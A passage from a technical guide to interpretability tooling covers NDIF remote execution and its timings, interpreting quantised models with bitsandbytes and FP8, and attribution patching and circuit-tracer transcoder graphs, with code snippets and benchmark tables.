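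Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2023, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. Each volunteer runs a few layers and passes the hidden states on. The researcher's own code stays on the researcher's machine, so the model can be shared safely without inspecting that code. But to patch the residual stream after layer 16, the researcher has to receive the hidden states at that layer, edit them and send them back before the remaining layers can run. The researcher can also host that layer, but hidden states still have to move in and out of the machine hosting it.

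Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals and NDIF by installing private copies of both on a server with one RTX A6000 GPU. The link to the client carried about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, where both returned the final hidden states. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the edit and computed the logit difference on the server, while Petals had to send hidden states over the link in both directions.

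This advantage grows with prompt length. At Llama-3.1-8B's width, the hidden states for 32 prompts of 20 tokens take up about 5 MB, which can be sent in less than a tenth of a second each way at 60 MB per second. At 2,048 tokens per prompt, sending them takes 9 seconds each way. A single server ran the whole model in the test, so a real Petals swarm, with delays between volunteers' machines, would probably be slower. However, NDIF also has to send the activations over the network if the researcher wants the activations themselves.

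### Local and remote timings

The main measurements cover eight models from OPT, Meta's family of open models, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the same four-H100 machine and patching task as in their comparison of libraries, and repeated each measurement 128 times. The averages below are in seconds.

| OPT model | Local loading | Local patching | Remote setup | Remote patching |
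|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 350M | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 30B | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' figures, patching alone was slower on NDIF at every model size, although they write that remote execution improves the runtime from about 3 billion parameters. The overhead was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds for models of up to 30 billion parameters, which fits their description of it as roughly constant, and 0.85 seconds for the largest. NDIF was faster only when the time to load the model was included, and then from 1.3 billion parameters.

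With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saves 23 seconds of loading time once but adds 0.85 seconds to each separate request, so a researcher with four H100s would save time by running the model locally after about 27 requests. With the 6.7-billion-parameter model, running locally becomes faster after 11. Grouping batches into a session increases the number of batches a researcher can run before NDIF becomes slower.

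The results for Llama-3.1 are similar. Patching the 8-billion-parameter model took 0.33 seconds locally and 1.00 remotely, a threefold difference. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the times were 1.99 and 2.37 seconds, an overhead of only 19%. The local times apply only to researchers who have the GPUs, and for most people who would consider NDIF, the realistic alternative is a smaller model.

### What NDIF offers now

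The service is free. NDIF's *Get Started* mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and links to a status page for the full list. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. It also says users can have other models deployed on demand, including checkpoints. The models NDIF names were all released between 2021 and 2025, so on-demand deployment matters to anyone who wants to study a newer one.

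NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, an undated copy of the project's home page, lists the hardware as one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each. It lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the 405B version and the full DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means the first two are ready to use and the others have to load first. Eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, which is enough for the 405B model in 16 bits or DeepSeek-R1 in 8 bits, but not both.

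According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing resources are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. People who don't write code can run experiments in Workbench, a web application. NDIF's introductory material doesn't give maximum job lengths, download limits or typical waiting times, so it's best to ask the team before planning a long run.

Users can compute gradients remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give examples that run attribution patching on the server, train a linear probe on the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and train a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the adapter example, the server creates the new weights and the optimiser, and returns only the trained weights. These examples use the older syntax.

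All users of a shared instance also get the same numerical precision and attention implementation. A researcher who needs attention patterns should first check that the hosted model runs with eager attention. Researchers can't run these experiments on closed models such as Claude unless the developers install a similar service.

### Running a separate instance

The server software is open source, and other institutions can install it. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did so for a pilot in May and June 2025, in which 16 researchers from seven European countries used NNsight as they would with NDIF. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot.

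The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB each, and two models could not share a GPU. GPT-2 small therefore occupied a whole GPU, although its weights take only a quarter of a gigabyte in 16 bits. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 took two GPUs, and a 70-billion-parameter version took the other five. The operators had to work out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

Requests ran in the order they arrived. There were more than 700 on the busiest day. Most succeeded, but models froze at times, and some models that spanned several GPUs crashed when users accessed their weights. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. The participants asked for automatic retries and for ways to select values on the server before downloading them.

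Participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half said the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third said 30 to 50%, and one person said more than 50%. Those shares are consistent with only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback.

They also tried to move the system to a university supercomputer with AMD GPUs. The PyTorch code needed only small changes, but the cluster didn't allow Docker, the container software NDIF is built around. It also gave each job a fixed time limit, which doesn't suit a service that keeps models loaded around the clock. In August 2025 the team planned to keep the Ansbach server running for selected pilot users and was negotiating access to a cluster of H200s.

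### Which experiments to send

A remote model suits experiments that do a lot of computation and return little data. These include patching, attribution patching and the logit lens, as long as the script reduces its results to a few numbers on the server. It makes sense to debug the script first on a small local model, where errors appear without a wait in the queue.

Collecting activations is a different matter. In Llama-3.1-70B, the residual stream takes 16 KiB per token and layer. At the 60 MB per second of the Petals test, a download would take roughly as long as this:

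| Saved activations | Size | Download |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of 1,000 prompts, one layer | 16 MB | 0.3 seconds |
| 500,000 tokens, one layer | 8.2 GB | 2.3 minutes |
| 500,000 tokens, all 80 layers | 655 GB | 3 hours |

A probe on the last token is therefore easy to train on the user's own computer. For a larger dataset, the training loop can run on the server, so that only the probe is downloaded. Sparse autoencoders are harder to train on NDIF because they need far more tokens and much longer training, which would delay other jobs in the shared queue. The Ansbach participants wanted built-in support for training them remotely. Work of that size belongs on a group's own GPUs, and so do experiments with confidential prompts, since NDIF sends every prompt to the server.

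## Analysing quantised models with bitsandbytes and FP8 weights

Researchers who can't send their prompts to a shared server can often fit a large model on their own GPUs by quantising it, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. The activations between layers usually stay in 16 bits, so most of the tools described so far need few changes. But rounding alters nearly every weight, so a finding from the quantised model may not hold for the original.

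### Number formats

In all the common formats, a group of weights shares one scale. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the simplest method, rounding to the nearest level. For weights $w_i$ and $b$ bits,

$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right).$$

If the largest weight in a group of four is 0.42, the 4-bit scale is 0.42 / 7 = 0.06, and the 8-bit scale is 0.42 / 127, or about 0.0033.

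| Original weight | Divided by 0.06 | Stored 4-bit integer | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.4200 |
| −0.13 | −2.17 | −2 | −0.12 | −0.1290 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0496 |
| −0.02 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.0198 |

If the first weight were 4.2, the 4-bit scale would be 0.6 and the other three weights would round to zero. Much of the design of these formats is meant to limit the error from such outliers.

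bitsandbytes is a library that Transformers can use to quantise a model while loading it. Its 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), gives each row of a weight matrix its own scale. During the multiplication it also rounds the layer's inputs to 8 bits, except in the few dimensions with unusually large values, which it multiplies in 16 bits. NF4, a 4-bit format in the same library, gives each block of 64 weights its own scale. Its 16 levels lie closer together near zero, where most trained weights are.

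FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. The common E4M3 variant has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with their size. It can represent multiples of 0.125 between 1 and 2, but only multiples of 2 between 16 and 32. GPUs such as the H100 can multiply FP8 numbers directly, and software that uses this feature rounds the inputs to FP8 as well as the weights.

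GPTQ and AWQ quantise a checkpoint in advance, usually to 4 bits. Bhandari and Wade (2026) write in *Steering Under Compression* that GPTQ uses approximate second-order information, while AWQ uses activation statistics to find the most important weight channels.

### Memory and speed

The first three columns below show the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits per parameter. The last two are estimates of the memory bitsandbytes needs in practice.

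| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | bitsandbytes 8-bit | bitsandbytes NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 9 GB | 6 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 141 GB | 71 GB | 35 GB | 73 GB | 43 GB |

The practical figures are higher because the embedding and unembedding matrices stay in 16 bits, and because NF4's scales add half a bit per weight. Double quantisation, an option that compresses the scales too, saves about 3 GB on the larger model. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 4-bit AWQ version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama runs on a single A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory.

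Quantising the weights doesn't shrink the activations, which the model computes afresh in 16 bits for every prompt. Saved residual streams and the KV cache therefore take up as much memory as they would in the unquantised model. Gradients with respect to activations normally have the same precision as the activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the values saved for a full backward pass over a 2,048-token prompt take nearly twice as much memory as the NF4 weights, even with FlashAttention.

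Researchers can compress saved activations separately from the model's weights, but this can lose features. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained sparse autoencoders on compressed activations from GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. Simple 4-bit rounding with one scale per token lost more of the original features than retraining with a different random seed did. Standardising each channel before rounding reduced the loss to less than that from changing the seed, with the same file size.

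A model can run slower with 4-bit weights than with 16-bit ones, because the GPU has to unpack the weights before multiplying them with 16-bit activations. When the model generates one token at a time, a kernel that unpacks the weights on the chip can still be faster because it reads only a quarter as much data. When the model processes several tokens at once, bitsandbytes unpacks each matrix into GPU memory and then runs an ordinary 16-bit multiplication. For the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it reads 3.5 GB, writes 14 GB and reads those 14 GB back, whereas the unquantised model only reads 14 GB.

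The patching experiment suits this method poorly because its prompts are short, so the arithmetic takes too little time to mask the extra memory traffic. With thousands of tokens, the arithmetic takes much longer and unpacking the weights adds little to the total time. Published timings are scarce, but Hugging Face's *Quantize Transformers models*, an older documentation page, reports that AWQ was about as fast as 16-bit inference and faster than the other methods it lists. The main reason to use 4-bit weights in interpretability work is therefore to save memory.

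### What still works

Only the loading call in the hook script has to change:

```python
from transformers import BitsAndBytesConfig

config = BitsAndBytesConfig(
    load_in_4bit=True,
    bnb_4bit_quant_type="nf4",
    bnb_4bit_compute_dtype=torch.bfloat16)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, quantization_config=config,
    dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda")
```

Both 4-bit options are worth setting because, by default, Transformers uses a different 4-bit format, FP4, and does the arithmetic in 32 bits, which is slower.

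bitsandbytes replaces the linear layers with its own versions, which take and return 16-bit tensors. Hooks therefore receive the same kinds of tensors as before, and code for probes and steering runs unchanged. The `read` and `patch` functions still work too, but the Louvre vector and all three logit differences should come from the same quantised model. A vector from the 16-bit model would mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of rounding.

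Gradients with respect to activations can also pass through frozen quantised weights. If a layer computes $y = \widehat{W}x$, where $\widehat{W}$ is the unpacked matrix, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \widehat{W}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} .$$

The backward pass needs the values of $\widehat{W}$ but no gradient for them. NF4 rounds the weights once, when the model loads, so PyTorch doesn't have to differentiate the rounding. LLM.int8() and FP8 multiplication may also round the inputs on every pass. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so libraries usually ignore it in the backward pass, which makes the gradient approximate.

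In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) ran integrated gradients on 8-bit and NF4 bitsandbytes models, so attribution methods work on these models. Support for FP8 is more recent. Version 5.22.0 of Transformers, released in October 2026, enables adapter training on FP8 weights, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Adapter training also requires gradients to pass through frozen layers.

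### What breaks

Problems most often arise when code reads the weights directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, `down_proj.weight` is normally a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix. After NF4 quantisation it's a single column of 29,360,128 bytes, each containing two weights. `bitsandbytes.functional.dequantize_4bit(w.data, w.quant_state)` restores the matrix. An 8-bit weight matrix is easier to misread because it keeps its shape but contains integers. An analysis that ignores the row scales will run without an error and give wrong results.

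Folding the normalisation layer's scale $\gamma$ into the next matrix, as TransformerLens can do, also fails on packed weights. Folding multiplies each column of the matrix by a different number, but the 64 weights in an NF4 block come from neighbouring columns and share one quantisation scale, so changing that scale cannot reproduce 64 different multiplications. The researcher would have to unpack the matrix and either keep it in 16 bits, which gives up the memory saving, or round it again, which changes the model.

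Direct logit attribution doesn't need folding, though. Llama's final normalisation and unembedding both stay in 16 bits, so the researcher can replace $u$ with $\gamma \odot u$ in the formula from the TransformerLens section.

Some fast kernels are written for inference and have no backward pass. This is common in inference engines and can also affect GPTQ and AWQ checkpoints in Transformers. Before a long attribution run, it's a good idea to call `backward()` on one short prompt and check that the gradient at an early layer exists and isn't zero.

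### Support in the main tools

| Tool | How to use quantised weights | Gradients | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | configuration at loading, or a ready-made checkpoint | yes with bitsandbytes; otherwise depends on the kernel | unpack weights before analysing them |
| TransformerLens 2.x | 4-bit bitsandbytes, for Llama models only | should work | turn off all weight processing |
| TransformerLens 3.x | load in Transformers, pass as `hf_model` | as in Transformers | skip weight processing in compatibility mode |
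| NNsight | load in Transformers, then wrap | as in Transformers | no quantised example on the package page |
| vLLM plug-ins | load a format that vLLM supports | no | test the chosen format first |

The Transformers route has the best documentation. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a complete 8-bit example and explains that other modules, such as LayerNorm, keep an ordinary data type. The TransformerLens bridge can accept a model loaded this way through the `hf_model` argument, which appears in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*.

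NDIF designed NNsight to wrap any PyTorch module, so it should work with any format whose layers are ordinary PyTorch modules. vLLM-Lens attaches PyTorch hooks to the model inside vLLM, according to *vllm lens*. Its package page doesn't discuss quantised weights, but a run on GLM-5, covered in the section on vLLM-Lens, shows that the tool can work with FP8 weights.

### Whether findings survive quantisation

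If a company serves the FP8 version of a model, that version is the right one to study. It matters whether findings transfer between versions when a researcher uses a quantised copy as a stand-in for the original, or applies a probe trained on the original to a quantised copy.

Steering vectors, which average over many examples, change little when a model is quantised. Bhandari and Wade extracted vectors for sentiment and for the length of reasoning from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the NF4 vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. Llama-3.1-8B, which they steered at layer 16, had the lowest NF4 values. Its range of 0.945 to 0.962 corresponds to angles of 16 to 19 degrees, which are small for vectors with 4,096 coordinates but not negligible.

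They also compared how much steering lowered accuracy on maths problems for the same change in sentiment. The loss of accuracy was about the same in 8 bits as in 16, while the NF4 result was inconclusive. Switching Mistral-7B to NF4 lowered its accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before they added any vector, a larger drop than steering caused.

Each model in that study used a vector from its own activations. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) instead tested whether steering fitted at full precision transfers to quantised models. It used Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with a method that reduces toxicity by pushing different tokens in different directions. On NF4 models, steering fitted at full precision never left significantly more toxicity than steering refitted on the quantised model. The confidence intervals do not rule out extra toxicity of up to 14% of the amount that ordinary single-vector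 steering leaves.

Probes also seem to work on quantised models, although most of the evidence comes from probes retrained at each precision. *DECK* compared last-layer activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 question-answer pairs.

*DECK* (2026) reported a mean cosine similarity of 0.98 between NF4 and 16-bit activations, and a probe trained on the 16-bit activations reproduced the NF4 result. Fu and colleagues trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 4-bit AWQ version. In both models, probe accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near 100%.

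*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a score of 0.998 out of 1 for probes on 4-bit models, but has no full-precision baseline. These results suggest that quantised activations still contain the information needed to detect hallucination, but they don't show that a probe trained on the 16-bit model will be as accurate on the 4-bit model, or that the same decision threshold will work.

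Individual SAE features appear more fragile. Duan ran the same SAE on activations from the original and rounded models, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two models correlated above 0.9 on the same tokens.

| Weight precision | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 bits | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 bits | 62.4% | 51.3% |
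| 5 bits | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 bits | 14.5% | 12.4% |

Features with high peak activations survived best. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

NF4, GPTQ and AWQ probably do less damage than the 4-bit row shows. Duan's method uses one scale for all the weights leading to an output, usually thousands, whereas NF4 uses one for every 64 weights. Duan's method also raised Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 46%.

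Duan's main claim is that perplexity can miss this damage. In the test, 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity by 5.6% even though 18.7% of its features fell below the threshold. But the unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in this test and 46 in a second one with longer contexts. Both are surprisingly high for this model, so the evaluation may have been faulty, and the improvement is weak evidence for the claim.

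Training a new SAE on the quantised model and matching its features to the old ones would be a poor test. Yeung found that a retrained SAE kept only 70.5% of the original features after one activation value in a million was changed by the smallest possible amount. Rounding the activations from 32 to 16 bits left 60.6%, and a new random seed left 23.0%. Most of the apparent loss from a small change can therefore come from retraining, so Duan's fixed SAE is the better design.

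Circuit discovery can fail when the activations lose precision as well as the weights. ACDC, an automated method, patches one connection at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rounded all of GPT-2's weights and activations to 8 bits and tested whether ACDC could still recover the known circuit for sentences like the John and Mary example. ACDC's score fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

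This happens because patching a single connection often changes an activation by less than the gap between two representable numbers. In E4M3, for example, 16 plus 0.5 rounds to 16. Wang and colleagues restored the score to 0.96 by keeping the attention head under test in 32 bits, the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in bfloat16. The run took 21 minutes instead of 99, and memory use fell from 6.2 GB to 4.2 GB. Ordinary NF4 loading keeps the residual stream in 16 bits, so it should avoid the worst of this problem, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

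Singh and Sajjad found almost no change after quantisation in the share of dead neurons, those whose activations stay near zero on a whole dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% in 16 bits and 23.43% in 4 bits. The number of neurons with a large influence on the answer changed more. In the three layers they examined, it fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but rose from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B. Even where the totals match, different neurons may matter.

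There is still little evidence on activation patching in large models with NF4 weights, a setup many researchers with a single GPU would want to use. With Llama-3.1-8B, they can test the effect of quantisation by running a few dozen prompt pairs in both NF4 and 16-bit and comparing the patching scores pair by pair. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they can do the 16-bit runs on a shared server if the prompts aren't confidential.

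## circuit-tracer: work that needs gradients and sparse features

Quantisation reduces the memory a forward pass needs, but activation patching still takes one pass for every site a researcher tests. Patching Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream at every layer and position of a 20-token prompt takes 32 × 20 = 640 passes. Attribution patching estimates all 640 results from two forward passes and one backward pass, so it needs software that can compute gradients.

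### What attribution patching saves

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* treats a patch as a small step and assumes the output changes in proportion to it. The estimated change in output is the dot product from the section on plain hooks, (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient. In the landmark experiment, the Louvre prompt is clean and the Colosseum prompt is corrupted, and the gradient comes from the corrupted prompt. If patching changes a two-number activation from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. Each additional site requires only one more dot product.

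Nanda reckons that a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the whole procedure costs about four. At the 33 milliseconds per pass that Hugging Face measured, that's 0.13 seconds, however many sites there are. Patching the sites one at a time would take much longer:

| Sites on a 20-token prompt | Forward passes | Time at 33 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 640 | 21 seconds |
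| Each attention head | 20,480 | 11 minutes |
| Each MLP unit | 9,175,040 | 3.5 days |

Running several patches in one batch shortens these times, but longer prompts and larger models lengthen them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion MLP units to test in a 70-billion-parameter model on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching is a poor choice for the 640-pass sweep. Running the sweep with exact patching takes only 21 seconds, and Nanda warns that attribution patching's estimates are bad for large activations such as the residual stream. The estimates are better for small activations such as the output of one head, where exact patching also starts to take too long.

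### Where the linear estimate fails

The problem appears in a toy attention head that can attend to only two tokens. If $s$ is the first token's attention score minus the second's, the head's weight on the first token is $a = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If full attention to that token raises the " Paris" logit by 4 relative to " Rome", the head contributes $D = 4a$ to the logit difference, and the gradient of $D$ with respect to $s$ is $4a(1-a)$.

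| Change in $s$ | True effect on $D$ | Linear estimate | With second-order term | Second-order, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −6 to 2 | 3.51 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 3.68 |

In the last row, the head gives the token almost no attention in the corrupted run, so a small change in $s$ has almost no effect and the gradient is 0.01. The patch moves $s$ far enough to switch the head's attention to the token, but the estimate misses 98% of the effect. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors for queries and keys. They fix them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

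Kramár and colleagues also found that the estimate can miss a head when effects cancel. If a head adds 3.0 to the logit difference directly and a later layer subtracts 2.7 in response, the true effect is 0.3. Overestimating the later layer's response by 11% brings the estimate to about zero. To catch these cases, they repeat the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero. This would take 32 backward passes for Llama-3.1-8B.

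Misses do more harm than false alarms because researchers normally run real patches only on the sites with the highest estimates. Those patches reveal any sites that don't matter, but an important site whose estimate is close to zero goes unchecked.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors on Llama-3.1-8B. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error divided by the range of true effects was 20% on a name-completion task like the John and Mary example and 53% on factual recall. The landmark experiment is closer to factual recall, although Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual recall prompts with a random token, which is probably a bigger change than naming a different building.

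Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. PyTorch never has to build $H$, because differentiating $g \cdot \delta$ once more gives $H\delta$ directly. On name completion, this reduced the error to 8%, and splitting the patch into five steps reduced it to 4%. On factual recall it barely helped, with 49% error remaining even after five steps. A single step can also overshoot. On Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%.

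The correction has to run separately for each component, so it loses the main advantage of attribution patching. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, it took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components with a high reliability score, $|\delta^{\top}H\delta| / (2|g\cdot\delta|)$. But the score contains the same second-order term as the correction, so computing it takes most of the compute needed for a one-step correction. The score is more useful for choosing which components should get the five-step correction or a real patch.

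### Why inference engines have no backward pass

vLLM turns off the recording that PyTorch needs for a backward pass and gives the spare GPU memory to the KV cache. Turning it back on wouldn't be enough. The cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens as plain numbers, with no record of how the model computed them, so a gradient would stop there. Many of the engine's fused kernels have no backward version, and its CUDA graphs contain only the operations of the forward pass. None of this matters to a company that serves a finished model.

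A project that needs both long answers and gradients can split the work between vLLM and Transformers. vLLM generates the answers, and the script saves their token IDs. Transformers then processes each prompt and answer together in a single forward pass and computes whatever gradients the researcher needs. The two programs round differently, so it's best to compare only values from the same program.

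Memory is rarely a problem on short prompts. For 20 tokens, the values that Llama-3.1-8B needs for its backward pass take about 0.1 GB. At 2,048 tokens they take about 11 GB with FlashAttention, and gradients for the weights would add another 16 GB. Four lines avoid most of this:

```python
model.requires_grad_(False)
model.enable_input_require_grads()
model.gradient_checkpointing_enable()
model.train()
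```

Freezing the weights removes the 16 GB. The second line makes the embeddings differentiable, so PyTorch still has something to trace. Checkpointing then reduces the 11 GB of saved values to about 0.5 GB. The last line is easy to forget, but Transformers ignores checkpointing unless the model is in training mode. Training mode is harmless for Llama, which has no dropout. In NNsight, a `with d.backward():` block gives the same gradients.

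### Transcoders

Attribution patching can show that an MLP matters without showing what it computes. Individual MLP units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates the MLP but has only a few units active at a time. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

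where $h$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{m}$ approximates its output and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{m}$ and the size of $z$, while the language model stays frozen. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the output tokens it promotes.

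A sparse autoencoder also produces features, but it reconstructs its input activation. With autoencoders before and after an MLP, the MLP still lies between the two sets of features. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so each feature has one vector that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the residual stream.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced circuit analysis with transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its search extended chains of features one step at a time and kept the strongest chains at each length. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that instead calculates the links between all the important features. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature in one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This avoids near-copies of the same feature across layers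 but requires many more weights.

### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

circuit-tracer is an open-source implementation of Anthropic's method. Anthropic credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who wrote it as Anthropic Fellows. A few lines produce a graph for the Colosseum prompt on Llama-3.2-1B:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
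    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B", "mntss/transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B")
graph = attribute(model, "The Colosseum is in")
graph.to_pt("colosseum.pt")
```

The work behind `attribute` goes as follows:

1. circuit-tracer runs the prompt and saves each layer's attention patterns, the denominators of its normalisation steps and the active transcoder features.
2. It replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation. On this prompt, the replacement model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original.
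3. It treats the attention patterns and denominators as constants. Attention still moves information between tokens, but now with fixed weights. The input to every feature, before the function $f$, is then a linear function of what earlier features, error terms and embeddings wrote.
4. For each target feature, it places the feature's encoder vector at the MLP's input and runs a backward pass. Gradients stop at the outputs of earlier MLPs, so the result includes only direct links.

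If $g_t$ is the gradient that reaches the place where source feature $s$ writes, $z_s$ the source's activation and $d_s$ its decoder vector, the weight of the edge from $s$ to target $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = z_s \,(d_s \cdot g_t) .$$

If the source has an activation of 3 and $d_s \cdot g_t$ is 0.2, the edge weight is 0.6. Removing the source then lowers the target's input by 0.6 if everything else stays fixed. A single backward pass gives the weights of all edges into one target. By default, circuit-tracer limits the graph to 7,500 features and ten output tokens and processes 256 targets at a time, which comes to about 30 batches of backward passes. The researcher can also start from a difference between two logits, such as " Paris" minus " Rome".

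These edge weights don't have the linear-approximation error of attribution patching, because the replacement model is linear. But holding attention fixed hides part of the computation. In the landmark experiment, a graph could show that attention carried a feature for Italy from "Colosseum" to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Colosseum".

The error terms are another weak point, since nobody can interpret them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, which leaves the rest to the error terms. A feature may also be missing because of a fault in the transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found features for the number 1 more often than for higher numbers in Qwen-3 models, and couldn't tell whether the models or the transcoders were responsible.

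A graph is therefore a hypothesis to test by changing features and running the model again. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, tested a graph from Gemma-2-2B for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included several features for Texas. They multiplied those features' activations by −4 and gave features for California ten times their usual activation. The probability of " Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and " Sacramento" replaced it as the most likely next token, at 30%. The test shows that these features can control the answer, but activations this extreme don't occur in ordinary text, so it is weaker evidence about how the model normally finds the capital.

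### Memory and run time

The transcoders usually take more memory than the model. Those for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. A set that wide for Llama-3.1-8B would take 86 GB in 16 bits, over five times as much as the model's weights. Cross-layer transcoders grow even faster, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for every layer they write to. With 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a cross-layer transcoder has 136 decoders and about 20 billion parameters, while the model has little more than one billion.

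circuit-tracer copes with this by leaving the decoders on disk and loading parts of them as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2-2B, which a free Google Colab GPU has, and up to 40 GB for larger models. With more memory, circuit-tracer can run larger batches and load less from disk.

According to the package page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, `--offload cpu` and `--offload disk` move data off the GPU, while `lazy_encoder` and `lazy_decoder` postpone loading a transcoder's weights. The lazy options need files in circuit-tracer's own format, and `save_transcoders_to_cache` converts other files to that format.

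System memory and disk space can run short too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features on a single 48 GB GPU. Loading it took about 96 GB of system memory, and the decoders still had to pass through the GPU in slices. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* recommends 3 TB of disk space for its models, transcoders and graphs.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that attribution on Qwen-3 models takes from a few seconds at 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two at 14 billion. Testing a graph can take much longer than making it. The patching sweep in *Circuit-Diff* covered 154,345 sites in 10.3 GPU-hours, or about a quarter of a second per patch, and used more compute than any other part of the project.

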